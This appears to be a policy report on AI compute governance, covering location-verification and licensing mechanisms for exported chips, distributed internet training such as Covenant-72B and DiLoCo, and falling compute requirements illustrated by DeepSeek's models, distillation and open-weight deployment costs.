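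Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A location check needs neither, since a signed reply doesn't let the landmark stop the chip or read its data. The June text doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches. Still, the firmware has to answer outside requests, and a mistake in it could give an attacker access.

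Customers may also not want Nvidia or the US government to know where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a chip could measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area. This would need better-protected hardware, because the inspector would have to trust the chip's own result. The locations of most data centres are hardly secret, so a rough measurement reveals little. Software that also monitors how the chips perform is more intrusive.

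The industry also worries about losing sales to competitors whose chips nobody tracks. The bill's sponsors replied, in the version they introduced in the US Congress in 2025, that better checks could allow looser controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to recommend such changes. Few buyers could switch to Huawei now because it is short of chips. If Huawei made enough chips for more buyers to switch, the industry's objection would be much stronger, and the department would have more reason to use its waiver.

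### How long new chips take to replace old ones

The requirement would apply when a chip crossed a border or changed hands abroad. A Malaysian data centre that installed its chips in 2025 and kept them would not have to add location checks. Engineers have demonstrated these checks on the H100, so manufacturers could offer the firmware for some older chips too, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

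The share of chips under the requirement would therefore depend mostly on how fast sales grow. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach 125 million by the end of 2027, when the requirement would start. About 75 million of those would have been sold in 2027 alone. If the growth continued, the share of the stock sold after the start would be

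share = 1 − 2.5^(−t),

where t is the number of years since the start. The table also shows what would happen if growth slowed from 2028.

| Yearly growth in sales from 2028 | Share at end of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5-fold | 47% | 69% | 81% |
| None | 38% | 55% | 64% |

The table shows shares of computing power, which describe coverage abroad only if foreign sales grow as fast as world sales. It also doesn't account for chips being retired. If owners scrap chips after five years, which is consistent with how quickly new models overtake old ones, all chips sold by the end of 2025 would be out of use by the end of 2030. That would raise the last column by at most four percentage points.

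So the requirement could cover most foreign chips within one to two years of starting, or three years after the bill became law if sales stopped growing. Most of the increase in coverage would come from new chips, while the old ones kept running. If 28% of the 125 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States, as Epoch AI's figures for sales since 2022 suggest, about 35 million would be exempt for as long as they weren't moved. They could support 1,200 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip lasted five years, the last of them would run until the end of 2032.

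The rising share helps a government that wants to keep China behind, because old chips soon become a small part of what a leading developer needs. It helps much less if the government wants to stop every large training run, since one such run needs less than 0.1% of the exempt chips.

Even if the Chip Security Act's location checks spread to more chips, they would not cover Huawei's. The bill's definition includes products similar to Nvidia's, but the United States has no practical way to make Huawei install a location-checking mechanism in chips it makes and sells in China. The checks would also not cover Nvidia chips already smuggled into China.

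### Licences that expire and sealed enclosures

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but it can't stop the chip from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. If these licences expired, a chip that stopped contacting the issuer would eventually stop working, so a smuggled chip would be useful to a buyer only until its licence ran out.

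*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several designs. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and counts down a usage allowance. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they are physically exposed. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a protected enclosure. This is easier to defend, but all data entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through the processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down.

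No enclosure can keep out a state with a good laboratory and enough time. Ansari argues instead for tamper evidence, where opening the enclosure leaves a mark that an inspector can find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. This would make it harder to copy a chip's key unnoticed, but it depends on someone being able to inspect the chip, so it would do little in a country that refuses inspectors.

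These mechanisms are much less ready than location checks. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, metering would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Nvidia's security objection is also much stronger here, because anyone who gained control of the licensing system could shut down data centres around the world. A foreign government might reasonably refuse to depend on chips that the US government could switch off.

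Location checks would mainly hinder front companies that order thousands of new Nvidia chips and can't show them running. To train a 10²⁶ FLOP model on chips not subject to these checks, an actor would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips or of older or smuggled Nvidia chips. The Chinese state and the largest Chinese companies can already get these. A company elsewhere could use a cluster it had bought before the requirement began, but if it legally assembled one later from second-hand chips, those chips would come under the requirement. A customer that only rents doesn't need exempt chips, because the chips it uses are where they are supposed to be.

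## Covenant-72B and training over the internet

Most proposals for governing compute assume that a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, where officials can find them. Distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model, would weaken that assumption. Small lots of smuggled, rented or older chips could together replace a large cluster, and regulators would have to track many small sites instead of a few very large ones. But distributed training doesn't make chips easier to get, and an actor still needs at least as many as before, usually more.

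Several start-ups already train models this way over ordinary internet connections. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described what they called the largest such run to date, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters (*Covenant-72B*, 2026).

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

During training, each chip processes some text and calculates small changes to the model's parameters that would make it predict that text better. The chips then average their proposed changes so that they all start the next step with the same model. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

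Home internet connections are far too slow to exchange a large model's changes at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 training steps. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

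DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. All sites start with the same parameters, θ_old. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps. If site m ends up with parameters θ_m, its change is

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.

The M sites exchange these changes and average them:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.

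Every site then updates the shared model,

θ_new = θ_old − α × Δ,

and the cycle starts again. If the step size α is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. This gives much better models than plain averaging, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

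A larger H reduces traffic but gives the copies more time to drift apart, and averaging very different copies can produce a model worse than any of them. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

### The traffic for a 72-billion-parameter model

At 32 bits per parameter, one full set of changes to Covenant-72B takes up 288 gigabytes. The sites exchanged changes every 30 steps, but that alone would not have been enough, so they also compressed them. Their software divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position in the block, which gives a compression ratio of

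(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Each site kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to its changes in the next round. Small changes in the same direction would therefore eventually add up to one large enough to send. This record probably makes such heavy compression possible. When Douillard and colleagues at Google rounded the changes to 2 bits, the model's prediction error rose by 32%, while rounding to 4 bits made almost no difference.

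Covenant's run took roughly 164,000 steps, based on its batch size and average number of sites. The table shows how long each site would have spent uploading at 110 megabits a second, the limit Lidin and colleagues give.

| Method | Sent per exchange | Exchanges | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 288 GB | 164,000 | 109 years |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 288 GB | 5,500 | 3.6 years |
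| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 5,500 | 9 days |

Ordinary runs often exchange 16-bit numbers, which would halve the times in the first two rows. The sites must also download one another's changes, so the real totals are higher in every row. Even so, the two techniques together reduce the traffic more than 4,000-fold.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1, trained in 2024, was the first model with 10 billion parameters to be trained across the world. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run with up to 14 sites at a time on three continents, using hardware from 30 providers. Each site had eight H100s, so the run never used more than 112 chips. Every 100 steps, the sites exchanged their changes to the model's weights, rounded to 8 bits.

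Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing. Lidin and colleagues calculate about 82% for the periods with 14 sites, when the chips computed for 38 minutes and then waited more than eight minutes for the exchange.

Training for Covenant-72B was open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, and the organisers' software checked whether each contribution improved the model. To catch people who copied others' work, it also checked that a contribution helped more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. Each round used contributions from at most 20 participants and an average of 16.9, which means about 135 B200s. At least 70 participants contributed at some point.

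In each round the chips computed for 20 minutes and, according to Lidin and colleagues, waited an average of 70 seconds for the exchange, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds, because uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second alone takes more than 140 seconds. Either the connections were faster than stated or the chips spent a smaller share of their time computing.

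Lidin and colleagues tested several models in the same way. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The compute figures are calculated with the usual approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or word fragments).

| Model | Trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
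|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2, 7B | In a data centre | 8 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience, 40B | Over the internet | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2, 65B | In a data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2, 70B | In a data centre | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

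Earlier internet-trained models were clearly worse than models from data centres. INTELLECT-1 did worse than a smaller Llama 2 model trained with slightly more compute, and Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B performs about as well as data-centre models of its size. After further training as a chatbot, it follows instructions better than K2's chat version but solves fewer maths word problems (64% compared with 79%).

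These comparisons are not controlled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training text probably accounts for some of Covenant's results. The scores suggest that training over the internet no longer has to reduce quality much for a model of this size. But about 140 H100s in one building could have done the same amount of training in 100 days, by the arithmetic used for other runs. Those chips would cost about $5 million at their launch price, and few proposals for governing compute would apply to a run that small.

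### Google's version

Google needs distributed training for a different reason. Its largest runs use so many chips that some are always failing, and in an ordinary run one failed chip can stop all the others. Earlier versions of DiLoCo also made every site wait for the slowest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program merges the changes from the sites that are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can catch up later. The sites also exchange the model in 24 pieces, one at each step, and continue training while the data is being sent.

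Google tested this on a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is much faster than a home connection but achievable with existing links between data centres (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was about as fast as it would be in one data centre. Exchanging changes at every step over the same links was more than ten times slower, but Google would normally reserve more bandwidth for such a run, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage.

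In separate tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, training across eight groups of chips produced models about as good as ordinary training did, with averages of 64.1% and 64.4% on one set of benchmarks. Small models trained across sixteen groups were slightly worse. Google's published evidence is better controlled than Covenant's but comes from smaller runs. The largest of these quality tests used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant's total.

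Douillard and colleagues also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Nobody has tried Decoupled DiLoCo on that many real chips, but in the simulation it spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best ordinary method.

The stage after this initial training is easier to distribute because the work is mostly generating answers, which sites can do independently. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) showed this with a 32-billion-parameter model.

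### How fast the runs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year, but at the end of 2025 it was still about 1,000 times as much as the largest internet runs used. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this before 2030.

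Covenant-72B, which finished after that estimate, suggests slower growth. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same rate as at the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, a 2025 model. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

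The gap in available hardware may also be larger than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 1/300 of what the largest data centres could deliver. The amount of text processed in each round implies an actual speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, which is less than 1/4,000 of what those data centres could deliver.

A fixed training threshold is much easier to reach than the frontier. If the largest internet run grew fivefold a year from Covenant's size, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. At 20-fold a year, it would pass 10²⁵ in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. Internet training is therefore a much greater concern for a government that wants to stop every large run than for one that wants to keep a rival behind.

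### Why the gap may persist

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one in a single data centre. Google later got better results with eight groups, and larger models seem to lose less efficiency. But Covenant combined at most 20 contributions at a time, so estimates for thousands of sites are little more than guesses.

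Memory is a problem because each site must hold a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.15 terabytes for 72 billion parameters. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes, and Covenant's software still had to keep moving data out of the chips' memory. A gaming computer has too little memory to join such a run. A trillion-parameter model would need more than ten of these eight-B200 servers at every site. Larger models therefore make each site easier to notice. Eight B200s already amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the level at which a proposed treaty would require owners to register a cluster.

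Developers can also split the model itself, so that each site holds only part of it. Pluralis Research, another start-up, has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. The sites then have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, which makes slow connections a bigger problem. Pluralis reduced this traffic by a factor of up to 100, but nobody has shown that the approach works for a model close to the frontier.

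Unlike a company with its own data centre, the organisers of an open run have to find participants, pay them and check their work. Covenant had fewer participants than planned, and its organisers had to extend the training schedule. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes in each round, but only about 17 of the submissions were used, partly because some failed the checks.

It is unclear how much compute volunteers or paid participants could pool, but Epoch AI looks at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The computers that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

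Both figures seem optimistic for AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that training is very different from simulating proteins, so Folding@home's speed does not carry over directly to AI training. Bitcoin grew because its participants could earn money immediately. People who own B200s can already earn money by renting them out, so an open training run has to offer at least as much to attract them.

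### A few huge sites or many small ones

Kryś and colleagues distinguish community runs like Covenant's from runs in which one company links its own data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Large companies do this mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

This does little to hide their runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, eight times the size at which a data centre is already easy to spot. Epoch AI also expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they spread runs this widely.

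Training runs on a moderate number of medium-sized sites could be a bigger problem for existing rules. The US limit on how much computing power a Chinese company can rent from one data centre or linked group works best if separate clusters are much less useful than one large cluster. Google's results make that less certain for a handful of well-connected sites, so regulators may need to know how much a customer rents in total, which no single provider can tell them.

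Open training runs are relatively easy to observe, even though they are spread across many locations. Covenant's participants registered on a public blockchain and exchanged their changes to the model through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American company. Anyone could follow the run, and Cloudflare could have interrupted it. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training network had yet operated without some central coordination, although several wanted to. A network that succeeded would be much harder to shut down, because there would be no organiser or company to approach.

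An actor that owned all the sites would not need a public network. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that limits on cluster size alone would not stop a determined developer. He estimates that the developer's hardware would cost from $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest estimates extrapolate far beyond any published run, since 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used.

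Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls still matter, because distributed training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce how many an actor needs. Controls on chip supply therefore remain more effective than rules that rely on finding large buildings.

Large technology companies and states with several data centres can already train across them. This takes fast connections between the sites and engineers who can run the software, but most of these actors could train at the same scale without splitting the work between sites. An open group could probably reach 10²⁴ FLOP now, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, if it found a few dozen participants with expensive servers and a way to pay them. It would need about ten times those resources to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require billions of dollars, tens of thousands of chips and a training method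 that works at a scale nobody has publicly tested.

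## DeepSeek and the falling compute needed for a given capability

Unlike distributed training, better training methods reduce the number of chips an actor needs. When the compute required for a given capability falls tenfold, anyone with a tenth of the old amount can build a model with that capability without importing more chips. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer that released its V3 model in December 2024.

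### V3's final run and what its price leaves out

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. For V3 that is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual approximation the run took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much.

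According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $5.6 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite taking 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million, on H100s).

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, though some people doubted them. They imply that each H800 did about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a third of its 16-bit peak, slightly below the 40% assumed earlier for other runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. Good engineering made V3 cheap, and its cost can be explained without hidden chips or an unknown method.

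The $5.6 million in DeepSeek's report covers only the final training run, not earlier research or the experiments that tested the design. It also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's launch price would cost about $70 million, excluding buildings and staff.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first US controls of October 2022. It has the H100's processing speed but slower links between chips, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened the limits a year later. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 shows hardware controls can't completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. That may be true, but V3 is weak evidence for it, because the controls initially allowed sales of the H800s that DeepSeek says it used. DeepSeek's chief executive said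 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them.

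The analysis of Chinese models mentioned earlier is Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and the finished weights keep traces of them. DePue searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce those traces. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched Blackwell, which he confirmed on physical chips. An earlier DeepSeek model matched Hopper, the generation that includes both the H800 and the banned H100. Because the match only identifies the kind of chip that generated the starting values, it makes training on Blackwells likely but doesn't prove it, and it can't show how many were used.

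This affects how much of DeepSeek's progress to credit to efficiency. V3 seems to have come mostly from doing more with ordinary chips, but its successors may owe part of their improvement to better chips that DeepSeek wasn't supposed to have.

### The models of 2026

The V4 preview of April 2026 came in two versions, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, which makes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat that of V3.2, V3's successor, on most benchmarks. (A base model is one that has finished pre-training but not the later fine-tuning.)

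By this arithmetic, V4-Pro's pre-training falls just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though later training may have pushed the total over. The threshold was meant to cover the most powerful models of its time, but the largest model of a leading Chinese developer is now only around that threshold.

DeepSeek followed V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. It uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took at most about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the two base models are equally capable, DeepSeek more than halved the compute needed for that capability in under five months. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about eightfold in a year, but a single pair of models, tested by the company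 that made both, can't establish a trend.

DeepSeek was confident enough in the smaller model to start sending V4-Pro's customers to it until V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). The company reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, 2026).

DeepSeek is no longer unusual. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for some models alongside it. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

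| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
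| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

By the end of 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) had each trained a model far better than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute. At the rental prices used earlier, the compute for one such run costs $7 million to $18 million.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress. The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted formulas relating a model's accuracy in predicting the text to its size, its data and its year. The compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved about every eight months, a decline of a little under threefold a year. Their 95% range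 for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a decline of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

Predicting text is only a proxy for what people want from a model, and most tests of more useful skills become too easy within a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address this by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that did. They estimate higher efficiency gains, about sixfold a year with wide uncertainty, but consider this broadly consistent with earlier work.

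The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a public index of model capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median result is that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is about 60-fold a year.

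MIRI measures how quickly followers catch up with a capability that somebody has already shown, and it includes training after pre-training. This is slightly different from what the other two measure, and it is more relevant for counting the actors who could get around compute chokepoints. Followers know that the goal is reachable, can read how others reached it, and can learn from the leader's outputs.

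The fall in compute is also very hard to measure. MIRI's estimates for individual capability levels range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. In the table above, DeepSeek's updated R1 equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute, which works out at nearly 4,000-fold a year. That rate can't be expected to last, because much of the difference probably came from existing differences in how the two companies train their models, rather than from discoveries made in those three months. A very large, inefficient model also inflates the estimate if it is the first to reach a level. Leaving out two suspected cases, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, lowers MIRI's average from about 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stays at 16-fold. MIRI's forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

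The cost of a given capability also falls because hardware improves. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation each year, and the compute required falls by a factor r, a 100-fold fall in cost takes

t = ln 100 ÷ ln(1.37 × r) years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute (r) | Time until the cost falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
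| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1 year |

Renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $170 million to $400 million, so achieving the same capability would cost $1.7 million to $4 million after one to three years. If a regime takes two years to negotiate, the number of actors it faces at the end would depend heavily on which row is right.

None of these rates has to hold. Epoch AI thinks the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change its estimates by almost a factor of ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress came in jumps. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from an older kind of network to the Transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, accounts for 72% of the gains measured in its experiments (on a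 logarithmic scale). The gains also depend on scale and may have totaled only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Small actors may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest, although 10¹⁶ FLOP is so far below V3's compute that the finding is hard to apply here. The threefold rate seems too low to describe how fast developers catch up, given how many passed GPT-4 with a fraction of its compute. The 60-fold rate seems to come from a few extreme cases.

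### Wider access and a moving frontier

Efficiency gains help leading developers as well as those behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more actors can afford a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that any developer can train a better model on the same budget. In their example, a company with a very large budget reaches a new capability first, and by the time a company with a moderate budget reaches it, the larger one has advanced further.

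How far behind the second company is depends on its compute and on the rate of progress. If it always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, and neither company adds chips, it will follow

ln 10 ÷ ln r

years later. That is 2.1 years at threefold progress, and 10 months at 16-fold.

Open-weight models allow a rough test, because most of their developers have less compute than the leading closed laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been, on average, four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points lower on the ECI. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Open models improved a great deal between the two estimates but got no closer to the closed ones, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would predict.

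The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point difference to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, and tests they can't see in advance tend to show a larger gap. *DeepSeek-V4* puts DeepSeek's own model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

Even eight months is much shorter than two years, so followers must have something besides ordinary algorithmic progress. Part of the explanation is that they can copy the leaders. Another part may be that closed laboratories don't put all their compute into a single model, so their advantage in any one run is smaller than their stock of chips suggests.

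A stable lag is fairly good news for a government that wants to keep a rival behind, because export controls can preserve a lead even while the rival's models improve quickly. If a government is worried about what people could do with a particular capability, the lag only gives it time to prepare. Once the access effect has brought that capability within reach of a hundred actors, it makes little difference that the leader has something better.

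### Copying from stronger models

"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name, since Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is consistent with this, since its post-training used no new algorithms and all the important changes were in how DeepSeek made the data and practice tasks. Outsiders can learn a method from a paper, but developers often keep good data private.

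A stronger model can supply such data through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers or judgements of answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach V3, and all of V3's post-training took about 5,000 chip-hours, under 0.2% of V3's training total. That figure excludes the compute used to develop R1.

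The dispute is over distilling other companies' models without permission. The official who spoke about the Blackwells also said that DeepSeek had probably distilled models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but The Straits Times did not report how much. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. DeepSeek says it has not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Because of the word "intentionally", the denial does not cover any text by OpenAI's models that DeepSeek collected incidentally from the web.

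Without figures, nobody outside these companies can say how much distillation shortens the lag. Distillation is unlikely to put a follower ahead of the leader, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. The follower also needs access to that model. A closed laboratory can refuse customers and monitor for suspicious use, but the developer of an open model cannot stop anyone from learning from it.

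Chip controls barely touch distillation. The leader's own chips produce the answers, and the follower needs only enough compute to learn from them.

### What it takes to run open weights

Anyone who downloads V4-Pro gets a model trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and does not have to do any of that computation. Hugging Face, the website where DeepSeek publishes the weights, could remove them, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

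Running the model takes mainly memory. A mixture-of-experts design saves computation, but all the parameters must still be available, because any of them may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters in 4 bits each, which makes at least 0.8 terabytes. With the rest at higher precision, a leading open model takes about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so

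1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5,

and 13 H100s can hold it. In practice an actor would use two standard servers with 16 chips, partly because each conversation also takes up memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $540,000 at their launch price, or between $900 and $2,200 a day to rent. They draw about 22 kilowatts, far too little for anyone to notice from outside.

That is less than a tenth of a typical order from the Chinese dealers who sell smuggled chips, and about a fiftieth of what the US rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company rent from one data centre.

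Altering an existing model also takes little compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the compute used for several publicly funded models. Training Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, from scratch took about 6 million chip-hours. Singapore's SEA-LION project used about 76,000 chip-hours to adapt Meta's Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asia by training it on another 200 billion tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the SEA-LION training would cost about $150,000, compared with $12 million for Apertus.

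The same is possible with much larger models. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Those chips provide roughly as much compute as 800 H100s. The claim came from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. Someone else could use further training to remove limits the original developer built into a model.

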